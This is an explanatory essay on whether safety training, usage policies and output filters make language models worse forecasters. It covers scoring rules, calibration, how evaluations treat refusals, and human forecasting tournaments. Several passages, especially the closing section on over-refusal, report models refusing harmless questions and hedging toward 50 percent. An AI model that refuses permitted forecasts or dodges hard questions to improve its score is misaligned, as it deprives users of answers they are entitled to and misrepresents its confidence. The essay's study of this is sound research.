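# Do safety and compliance constraints make language models worse calibrated forecasters?

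## Calibration, forecasts and the constraints placed on language models

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can estimate the probability of future events, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June or a ceasefire lasting the year. The companies that sell these models train them to refuse dangerous requests, set rules for how customers may use the answers, and run filters that block some answers. Some of these restrictions apply directly to forecasts, because a forecast can also be investment advice, a medical prognosis or a claim about who will win an election. The question is whether the restrictions make the forecasts worse.

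The usual worry, that constraints make a model worse calibrated, covers only part of what could go wrong. A restricted model might answer fewer questions, answer every question with a probability too close to 50 percent to act on, or give confident forecasts that turn out wrong too often. These faults show up in different measurements, and a model can have one without the others.

### Forecasts and how to score them

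A forecast is a stated probability that a defined future event will happen by a defined date. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example from the platforms where people compete at forecasting, which is whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The question came with a paragraph of background and a rule for settling it, which required the rocket to leave the pad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Halawi and colleagues tested models only on questions published after the models' training data ended, so no model could have read the answer.

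Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events it gives a 70 percent chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be well or badly calibrated.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
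|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The top row reads: the model gave five events a probability of 80 percent, and four of the five happened, which is 80 percent of them. The bottom row reads: it gave five other events 20 percent, and one of them happened. Stated probability and observed frequency match in both rows, so on this record the model is perfectly calibrated, even though two of the ten events went against it. (Ten forecasts are far too few to establish this in practice. One more surprise in the top row would have cut its frequency to 60 percent.)

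Five of the ten events happened, so a model that forecast 50 percent for every event would also have been perfectly calibrated. Its forecasts would have been useless because they lacked resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

The Brier score takes in both properties. For each question it is the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

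(f − o)²

The scores are then averaged over all questions, and a lower average is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Eight of the ten forecasts above score 0.04 and two score 0.64, for an average of 0.16. Other answers to the same ten questions would have scored as follows.

| Answers given | Calibrated? | Brier score |
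|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | No, too cautious | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | No, too bold | 0.20 |
| 50% throughout | Yes | 0.25 |

Excess caution and excess boldness raise the Brier score by the same amount here, so a score of 0.20 could come from either. The score can be split into parts: it equals the squared calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen. For the 60-and-40 answers that is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25. Their resolution of 0.09 matches that of the original answers because they still sort the events into the same two groups. Someone who noticed the pattern could therefore recover the lost accuracy by reading every 60 as 80 and every 40 as 20. Such a correction, fitted on past forecasts and applied to new ones without retraining the model, is called recalibration. It cannot improve the last row, where the answers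 no longer separate the events into groups.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice today's values. He wanted a score whose expected value is best when forecasters report what they actually think, which was later named a proper scoring rule. He also printed a calibration table for 85 real rain forecasts. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. Brier suggested that they adjust their scale, which is recalibration by hand, and warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not by itself make forecasts useful. He thought the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1.

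His warning applies to the expected calibration error, a measure often used in research on language models. To compute it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and observed frequency across the groups. In the example, the error is zero for both the informative model and the one that always answers 50 percent.

These figures exclude refusals, which are responses that decline to give the requested probability. If the model had refused the two questions whose outcomes went against its forecasts, its Brier score would have dropped to 0.04, but its user would have had two fewer forecasts.

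### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It has no particular tendency to follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model treating an instruction as a passage to continue. Post-training is all the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Developers usually begin with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses. In preference training, which follows, people compare alternative answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model rates highly. A shortcut called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model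 on the preferred and rejected answers. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, distinguishes these methods, which all change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), from prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

Safety training is the part of post-training meant to prevent harmful output, and its classic form is refusal training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. For GPT-5, the company replaced this with a method that grades the answer. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful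 it is, and an evasive answer to a permitted question should also get little. One of the paper's test prompts, about firing circuits for fireworks, asks for a misfire probability along with the technical details, and GPT-5 withheld both. A model can therefore withhold a probability because the same prompt asks for unsafe details.

Safety training is easily confused with post-training as a whole, and much of the argument over forecasts depends on distinguishing them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the post-training recipe of Olmo 3, a model family documented stage by stage in *Olmo 3* (2025), with 2.1 million supervised examples followed by 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a dataset listed under safety, supplied about 11,000 of the supervised examples, while logic puzzles supplied about 160,000. Further training also does not always make a model safer. *Evaluation and Restoration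 of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers at each stage. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 39.0 percent in the base model to 3.0 percent after instruction tuning, rose during preference training, and ended at 3.9 percent after reinforcement learning.

If an assistant forecasts worse than its base model, the cause could be the safety examples, the logic puzzles used in training, or a chatty style that raters liked. To attribute the difference to safety training, researchers need to compare models that differ only in that training. Yuan and colleagues came close to this with two models that had the same architecture and otherwise identical training. They taught one to refuse, trained the other by the newer method, and graded both on safety and helpfulness. Forecasting research would need a similar pair, preferably with a third model that had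 no safety training.

### Three layers of constraint

A compliance constraint is a limit that comes from law, usage policy or product rules. A company can apply it through training, instructions or filters. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's use of all three. A usage policy sets out what customers may do, and the safeguards team helps decide which traits to train into the model. Separate models called classifiers monitor conversations as they happen. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it entirely.

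Behavior that a company trains into a model is present in every copy of its weights. Customers who use the model through an API get it too, and instructions in a prompt do not reliably remove it.

A usage policy binds the customer and affects the model only if someone trains the model on it or writes it into a prompt. A system prompt, the text a provider places ahead of the user's first message, acts on the model directly. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for one of its chat models, instructs the model to respond with facts "rather than confident recommendations" to questions such as whether to make a trade. It does not specify whether a 70 percent chance that a share price falls counts as a fact or a recommendation, and under a cautious reading the user would not get the forecast. Researchers who have the instruction can easily test its effect by running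 the same questions with and without it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared successive versions of Anthropic's prompts and found substantial changes, as well as signs that important portions remain unpublished.

Some constraints are filters that operate outside the model. In December 2023 Google announced that it would restrict Gemini's responses to election questions, and 9to5Google reported in 2024 that a user who asked for a predicted winner got a stock reply and a pointer to Google Search. That reply does not show how well the underlying model would have forecast the race. Google has since loosened the restriction. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found Gemini responding to election queries by June 2026, and *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*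 (Richardson, 2026) describes Google adding voting information and live results to the app.

A filter can also change which model answers. Anthropic routes some queries sent to its Fable 5 models, on topics such as cybersecurity, to Opus 5 instead, and acknowledges that harmless requests are sometimes rerouted too. Anyone scoring forecasts on those topics could therefore be grading a different model from the one they selected.

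### Two ways to get a probability out of a model

At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. A researcher can ask the model a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" gets 0.62 and "No" gets 0.31, with the rest spread over other tokens, the implied forecast, or token probability, is 0.62 / 0.93, about 67 percent. The researcher can also ask for a number, and the model's written answer, such as "55%", is the stated probability. The two need not agree, because the stated probability is itself generated text. Training that changes how a model words its answers can change either one without changing the other.

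Most users see only the number the model states. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that any model with a text interface can provide this number, while deployed systems often hide token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds that the field has also shifted toward stated numbers because of doubts about whether token probabilities stay trustworthy after post-training. However, research reviewed in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that stated numbers cluster on a few values of the scale unless models are specifically trained to avoid this.

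Stated probabilities and token probabilities are hard to compare because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of factual questions. They kept each answer and its stated probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which measure looked better calibrated. A study that compares a base model's token probabilities with an assistant's stated ones therefore changes both the model and the measure, and its result may not carry over to studies that measure confidence differently.

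Kim and Kang's questions also had known answers. Much of the research on calibration in language models uses such questions to test whether a model's confidence in a factual answer matches how often it is right. Forecasts concern events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet, so good calibration on trivia is at best weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when forecasting events such as elections.

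Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add a third signal, behavior, such as doubtful wording and refusals. Doubtful wording is different from the kind of hedging that affects scores, which is reporting a probability closer to 50 percent than the model's evidence warrants. If a model forecasts 90 percent and adds three sentences of disclaimers, the disclaimers don't change its Brier score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, which leaves most of the measuring to outsiders.

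### Two conjectures and four routes

Two papers from 2024 started the discussion. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT less likely to give predictions because heavy use of it for forecasting could break the company's rules. Halawi and colleagues found that their system rarely gave very low probabilities, and hypothesized that safety training had made the model hedge.

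These guesses about causes concern different faults. Refusal would leave a forecast missing, while hedging would move it too close to 50 percent. Constraints could also damage forecasts in two other ways. A model might avoid predicting particular outcomes, such as a death or a war, while forecasting normally elsewhere, which would bias its forecasts on some topics but might not show up in an overall average. Post-training might also make a model overconfident, pushing its probabilities toward 0 and 100 percent. Because hedging and overconfidence have opposite effects, a model subject to both could look well calibrated on average while being underconfident on some questions and overconfident on others.

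## How scoring rules and human tournaments treat caution

Whether hedging looks worse than overconfidence depends partly on the scoring rule. Suppose an event has probability p and a forecaster reports q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (q − 1)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

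The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no forecaster can reduce it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for reporting something other than p. It is zero only when q equals p, which makes the Brier score proper, and it depends only on the distance between the two numbers. If the true probability is 80 percent, hedging to 60 percent and overstating to 100 percent each add 0.040 to the expected score, while overstating to 99 percent adds 0.036.

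The other common choice is the logarithmic score, or log score. Written as a loss, so that lower is better, it is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Reporting q instead of p adds, on average,

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This penalty depends on ratios. Raising a forecast from 99 to 99.9 percent hardly changes the probability of "yes", but it divides the probability of "no" by ten, and if the answer turns out to be no, the loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) ranks the log score as the harshest of the three most widely used proper rules toward extreme overconfidence. The spherical score, which is the mildest, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The table gives the expected penalty for each report when the true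 probability is 80 percent. The columns use different units, so values can only be compared within a column.

| Reported probability | Brier cost | Log cost | Spherical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.040 | 0.09 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.19 | 0.118 |
| 99% | 0.036 | 0.43 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.040 | infinite | 0.025 |

The Brier score penalizes the overstatement to 99 percent slightly less than the hedge to 60, the spherical score penalizes it half as much as the hedge, and the log score almost five times as much. All three rules are proper, so an honest forecaster should report 80 percent under any of them. But they differ in which error they penalize more, so two researchers using different rules could rank the same overcautious and overconfident models in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

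The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scores on the log rule, and its *Scores FAQ* works through a similar case. The Baseline score is 0 for a forecast of 50 percent and 100 for a perfect forecast. Someone who believes the probability is 80 percent can expect 28 points for reporting 80 percent, 21 for reporting 90 percent, and −34 for reporting 99 percent, so they can expect a better score from reporting 50 percent than from reporting 99 percent.

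Infinite losses are awkward to average, so people who use the log score usually cap it. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1 and 99.9 percent on yes-or-no questions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a benchmark for language models that forecast, raises any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 before taking the logarithm. With that floor, the penalty for the 100 percent report in the table would be 0.88. A floor of 0.01 would reduce it to 0.42, so the measured penalty for overconfidence depends partly on the choice of floor.

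The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. If a forecaster reports 10 percent for an event whose true probability is 2 percent, the error adds 0.0064 to the expected Brier penalty, less than a sixth of what reporting 60 percent instead of 80 adds. Reporting 2 percent when the true probability is 10 percent also adds 0.0064. Under the log score, overstating the risk adds 0.05 and understating it adds 0.08. Metaculus prefers log scores partly because it is interested in consequential tail events. Halawi and colleagues observed that their system rarely gave very low probabilities, a fault of this sort that would barely affect an average Brier score.

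How much hedging worsens a score also depends on how much the forecaster knew. A model that moves every forecast halfway from the true probability to 50 percent raises its expected Brier score by 0.051 on an event with a true probability of 95 percent, but by only 0.0006 on one with a true probability of 55 percent. On a set of questions that nobody could answer with much confidence, a model that hedges heavily will therefore score almost as well as it would without hedging.

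### Calibration without information

The split of the Brier score described earlier, into calibration error, resolution and a term for the events themselves, is the work of the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. To apply it, sort N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts at probability f_k, and a fraction o_k of its events happened. The fraction for all events together, the base rate, is o. Then

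Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

Murphy called the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error, so a lower value is better. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, computed all three for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and got a Brier score of 0.016 − 0.182 + 0.240 = 0.074. The analysts' resolution offset about three quarters of the uncertainty term, and their calibration error added only a little to the score.

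A forecaster who always reports the base rate, o, is perfectly calibrated but never separates likely events from unlikely ones, like the earlier model that answered 50 percent throughout. Reliability and resolution are both zero, so the score is o(1 − o). Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* uses 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, of which 36 percent resolved yes. A constant forecast of 36 percent scores 0.230 on them. An average of the participants' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones, scored 0.122.

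*ForecastBench* (2024), the paper behind a language model benchmark of the same name, associates a score of 0.25 with an uninformed forecast of 50 percent. The constant forecast beats that score, so a model that beats it by a few hundredths may have learned only that most questions on forecasting sites resolve no.

### What to do with a refused question

All of these formulas need a number, and a refusal does not include one. Whoever runs the evaluation has to decide how to handle the missing forecast, and that decision can determine the ranking.

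Suppose two models face ten questions, six easy and four hard. Model A answers all ten and averages a Brier score of 0.04 on the easy ones and 0.20 on the hard ones. Model B refuses the hard ones and averages 0.06 on the easy ones. A crowd of human forecasters averages 0.16 on the hard questions.

| Treatment of B's four refusals | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0.104 | 0.060 | B |
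| Fill in 50 percent | 0.104 | 0.136 | A |
| Fill in the crowd's forecast | 0.104 | 0.100 | B |
| Score only the six questions both answered | 0.040 | 0.060 | A |

B is the worse forecaster on every kind of question it answers, but it leads under two of the four treatments. Leaving unanswered questions out of the score rewards B for avoiding the hard ones. Filling them in with the crowd's forecast gives B credit for other people's skill, and any model would gain by refusing questions on which its own forecast was likely to score worse than the crowd's.

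Treating a refusal as a 50 percent forecast comes closest to the position of a user who asked for a probability and got none. The refusal then gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is not always a penalty, because a sufficiently overconfident model scores worse than that when it answers. If a model claims 95 percent for events that happen 60 percent of the time, its expected score is 0.24 + 0.35², or about 0.36, so refusing would improve its average.

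Metaculus gives forecasters a score of 0 for any period in which they have no active forecast. On the Baseline score, a 50 percent forecast would also earn 0. The Peer score measures how far a forecaster's log score exceeds the average of everyone else's on the same question, so an average participant would earn 0. Tournament rankings add up the Peer scores, so a good forecaster misses out on points by not forecasting, while a bad one avoids losing them. Metaculus also hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions, because otherwise people could do well by copying it.

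Evaluators can instead correct for which questions a forecaster answered. In the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, people picked their own questions, so the researchers standardized scores within each question before comparing groups. ForecastBench similarly subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score and adds back the average difficulty, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). Since March 2026 its official measure has been 100 × (1 − the square root of the mean adjusted score), which puts 50 percent forecasts near 50 and perfect ones near 100. Such corrections remove the reward for avoiding hard questions without penalizing missing answers. They also discard what the choice of questions might reveal about the forecaster. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017)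 proposed using that choice as evidence of ability.

The Brier score for the intelligence forecasts depends on how missing probabilities are treated. About 16 percent of the unconditional forecasts that Mandel and Barnes collected had no number because the analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Leaving these forecasts out gave the Brier score of 0.074, and counting them as 50 percent raised it to 0.097, almost a third worse. Readers can be asked to supply the missing numbers, but their answers may reflect their own views. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on an earlier comparison of the two, points out that the probabilities readers inferred from the reports correlated strongly with those readers' own forecasts. A researcher who infers a probability from a model's evasive paragraph runs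 the same risk.

### The Good Judgment Project

Most of what researchers know about improving human forecasts comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent. By the arithmetic above, that choice limits how much hedging can worsen a forecaster's score.

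Mellers and colleagues ran randomized experiments during the tournament's first two years, with 199 questions and about 2,200 participants in the first year and 1,600 in the second. In the first year they assigned people to no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability, which covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. Each training course took about 45 minutes. Separately, they assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of others' forecasts, to work in teams, or to trade in a prediction market, whose results they reported elsewhere. In the second year they kept the most effective conditions and placed the 60 best performers, the top 2 percent, in five elite teams of "superforecasters".

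Forecasters trained in probability did better than those trained in scenarios, who did better than those with no training. Teams did better than people who could see the crowd's forecasts, who did better than people who couldn't. The second-year results below cover questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project published its scores on Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, and the figures here are halved to fit a 0-to-1 scale.

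| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret than the other differences because the study design cannot separate its possible causes. They were selected for skill, worked with other skilled people, and put in far more effort, making 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. Their second-year results are evidence against luck, since a lucky group would have slipped back toward the average and they did not.

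At every level of confidence, the outcome these forecasters thought more likely came true less often than they had predicted, and the gap was widest at 100 percent. Forecasts of 100 percent made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70 percent of the time. Training reduced this overconfidence. It also raised resolution, which means the forecasters got better at telling events apart. Making the same forecasts less extreme could not have raised resolution. The main results also held under the log and spherical scores, so the ranking did not depend on the scoring rule in this case.

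Good forecasters can still score badly on a single question. In one case, forecasters estimated the probability that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near the historical rate of 20 percent and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on the question (0.72) than untrained individuals (0.66), presumably because the individuals had kept their probabilities higher. A small evaluation with a few such surprises can make timid forecasters look more skilled than they are.

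### Why averaged forecasts are too timid

Individual forecasters in the project were overconfident, but the average of their forecasts was not confident enough. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains how both can be true. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100 percent. When an event is nearly certain, random error can push a forecast far below the true probability but only slightly above it, so the errors don't cancel and the mean moves toward 50 percent. Taking the median instead avoids this.

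The median does not correct the other distortion, which arises because each forecaster has seen only some of the evidence. A sensible forecaster stays cautious to allow for the rest, and averaging cautious forecasts keeps that caution even when the group as a whole has seen everything. Suppose three analysts start from even odds and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70 percent. Their average is 70 percent, but someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, and forecast about 93 percent. If all three had read the same news article, 70 percent would have been right.

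The remedy is to extremize, meaning to push the average away from the middle. A common formula turns an average forecast f into

f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

where an exponent a above 1 makes the forecast more extreme and one below 1 makes it less so. In the example with three analysts the right exponent is 3, and with the shared article it is 1. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a method of combining forecasts with a single adjustable parameter and found that it beat several widely used alternatives on 69 geopolitical events forecast by more than 1,300 experts. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged them on the log-odds scale, which improved the Brier score by 26.7 percent over a simple average.

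The Good Judgment Project's winning formula used such an exponent. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the formula beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60 percent. That gain cannot all be attributed to extremizing, because the formula also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people with good records.

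Sevilla raised the objection that anyone who picks the exponent after seeing the outcomes will find one that works, and tested it on the 899 Metaculus questions. An exponent of 1.55, fitted in hindsight, improved the score of the average of log odds from 0.116 to 0.111. A rule that Neyman and Roughgarden derived from theory, which sets the exponent from the number of forecasters (close to 1.73 for a large crowd), also scored 0.111 without any fitting, so hindsight probably does not explain the gain.

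Sevilla got a further improvement, to 0.106, by pushing forecasts away from the base rate of 36 percent instead of from 50 percent, although that base rate was known only afterward. The choice of starting point can change the direction of the correction. If a type of event happens 10 percent of the time and a crowd says 20 percent, the crowd has seen evidence that raises the risk. With an exponent of 2, extremizing away from 50 percent cuts the forecast to 6 percent, while extremizing away from the base rate raises it to 36 percent. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremizing more precisely as moving forecasts away from a prior probability. For a rare event, a forecast closer to 50 percent may therefore be bolder than one at the base rate.

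### Words in place of numbers

Cautious institutions often avoid giving a numerical probability. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30 percent, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when put into vague language. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made for the Good Judgment Project on 380 questions, rounded each one to the midpoint of the range that a verbal expression covers, and scored the forecasts again. Phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is probably true, divide the probability scale into two ranges, with midpoints of 25 and 75 percent.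 Low, medium and high confidence divide it into three ranges, and the terms that US intelligence agencies have used since 2015, from "remote" to "almost certain", divide it into seven.

| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven terms | Three levels | Two verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | +0.8% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
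| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

The figures are average increases in the Brier score, so a larger figure means a greater loss of accuracy. The largest can make a modest absolute loss look severe, because even a small increase is proportionally large when the original score is close to zero. For example, a superforecaster who gives 97 percent to an event that happens scores 0.0009, and rounding to 75 percent raises this to 0.0625, nearly seventy times as much. The medians are lower, at 55 percent for three levels and 142 percent for two. The ordering is the same throughout, and the best forecasters lose the most because their forecasts contained the most information for rounding to remove. In Murphy's terms, rounding merges groups of forecasts that the forecaster had distinguished, and no later correction can separate them.

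Friedman and colleagues simulated vagueness rather than randomly assigning people to use words or numbers, so their experiment does not measure any further error readers might add by misunderstanding vague forecasts. Under the log score, rounding the most extreme forecasts into seven equal ranges improved ordinary forecasters' scores by a median of 7.5 percent, because it pulled their misplaced certainty back to 7 or 93 percent. The same rounding made the superforecasters' extreme forecasts 55 percent worse at the median. A blanket rule against extreme probabilities therefore helps overconfident forecasters but makes the scores of other forecasters much worse.

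### Accountability and underconfidence

The volunteers in the tournaments got a flat payment regardless of accuracy, and the most they could lose from a bad forecast was a place on a leaderboard. Intelligence analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and governments. Mandel and Barnes studied 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, using reports from March 2005 to December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts assigned their forecasts probabilities on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. The finished reports did not include these numbers. Outside experts later coded what had happened.

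In 94 percent of their forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50 percent, but they were underconfident. Their probabilities tended to be closer to 50 percent than the observed frequencies were. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 12.7 percentage points, and it was wider on harder questions and, separately, on questions that mattered more to policy makers. Even so, few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, where someone simply playing safe would put them.

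Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the pattern. They cite laboratory work in which people who expected to have to justify their predictions about others' personalities became less overconfident. They also contrast their analysts with the academic experts in an earlier study by Tetlock. Those experts were overconfident, and they knew that researchers would analyze their forecasts anonymously and in bulk. The explanation fits the wider gap on important questions, but it wasn't tested, since every analyst in the sample was accountable. Review could also have contributed, because each forecast passed through a manager and often several colleagues, and a figure negotiated among several people may be too close to 50 percent, as an average of their forecasts can be. Another possible cause is that the scale had no point between 90 and 100 percent, so an analyst who believed 95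 percent had to either understate the probability or claim certainty.

Easy questions are a less likely cause of the underconfidence. People tend to be underconfident on easy problems and overconfident on hard ones, and these analysts showed the reverse. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found underconfidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the good results.

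A small calculation shows how blame could produce this. Suppose an analyst believes an event is 95 percent likely, has an incentive to minimize the Brier score, and also suffers a penalty B whenever a forecast of 90 percent or more turns out wrong. Reporting 89 percent instead of 95 raises the expected Brier score by 0.0036 and avoids an expected penalty of 0.05 × B. Hedging is therefore the better choice whenever B exceeds 0.072, on a scale where the worst possible Brier score is 1. Even a mild penalty for conspicuous failure makes a proper scoring rule improper.

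Blame can also push forecasters toward too many or too few warnings, rather than toward 50 percent, depending on the latest scandal. Tetlock and Mellers, in a 2011 article on managing intelligence agencies, wrote of "accountability ping-pong", which Mandel and Barnes describe as a reactive shifting of tolerance between false alarms and misses. An agency condemned for missing an attack starts to warn too readily, then warns too little after it is condemned for a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers proposed judging analysts on their accuracy over many forecasts, and Mandel and Barnes likewise argue that an objective scorecard might relieve the pressure.

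Mandel and Barnes consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in intelligence work, partly because it can be corrected afterward. Applying the extremizing formula to the analysts' forecasts with an exponent of 2.2 reduced the typical gap from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose the exponent using the same forecasts, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. They also tried a version that kept to the analysts' own scale, turning 75 percent into 90 and 90 percent into 100, which improved calibration nearly as much. Under the log score, though, a single miss among the new 100 percent forecasts would incur an infinite penalty. If policy makers had already learned to read the analysts' 75 percent as 90, correcting the reports without telling them would have led them to correct the forecasts a second time.

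### From analysts to models

Scoring rules work the same way for language models as for people, and averaging can make forecasts from either too cautious. If a system queries one model ten times and takes the mean, the result will drift toward 50 percent when the true probability is near 0 or 100 percent, even if the model had no safety training. But the ten answers come from the same weights and often draw on the same retrieved articles, so they are less independent than forecasts from people with separate evidence. An extremizing exponent that suits a human crowd may therefore be far too large for them.

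Accountability transfers less well to models. An analyst hedges in anticipation of a meeting that could go badly, and a model has no career to protect. The extra penalty in the calculation above could still carry over. If the people or reward models that grade answers during post-training penalize a confident forecast that looks reckless more than they reward one that is right, training will favor hedging, whether or not the model anticipates anything. Studies of Canadian analysts cannot show whether developers' training has done this, which depends on the training data and the grading.

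If a penalty of this kind is at work, a model's forecasts should depart further from the evidence on consequential or sensitive questions than on trivial ones of equal difficulty, and an average over all topics could hide the difference. The human results give no reason to expect overconfidence rather than underconfidence in advance, since volunteers in a tournament were overconfident and government analysts were underconfident. They also don't settle the cause, because nobody could have the same analysts forecast the same events again without their managers. Researchers who have a model's weights from before and after safety training can make that kind of comparison by putting identical questions to both versions.

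## When models decline to give a forecast

Researchers have compared what models refuse before and after safety training, using requests that sound dangerous rather than forecasting questions. Their experiments show how training models to refuse harmful requests can make them refuse harmless ones too.

### How refusals spread

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful prompts paired with refusals, along with a larger number of ordinary instructions and answers. The model then also refuses some harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. A common example is a programmer's question about how to "kill" (stop) a running Python process. Models could refuse forecasting questions for the same reason. Someone who asks how likely a head of state is to be assassinated this year uses many of the same words as someone planning the assassination.

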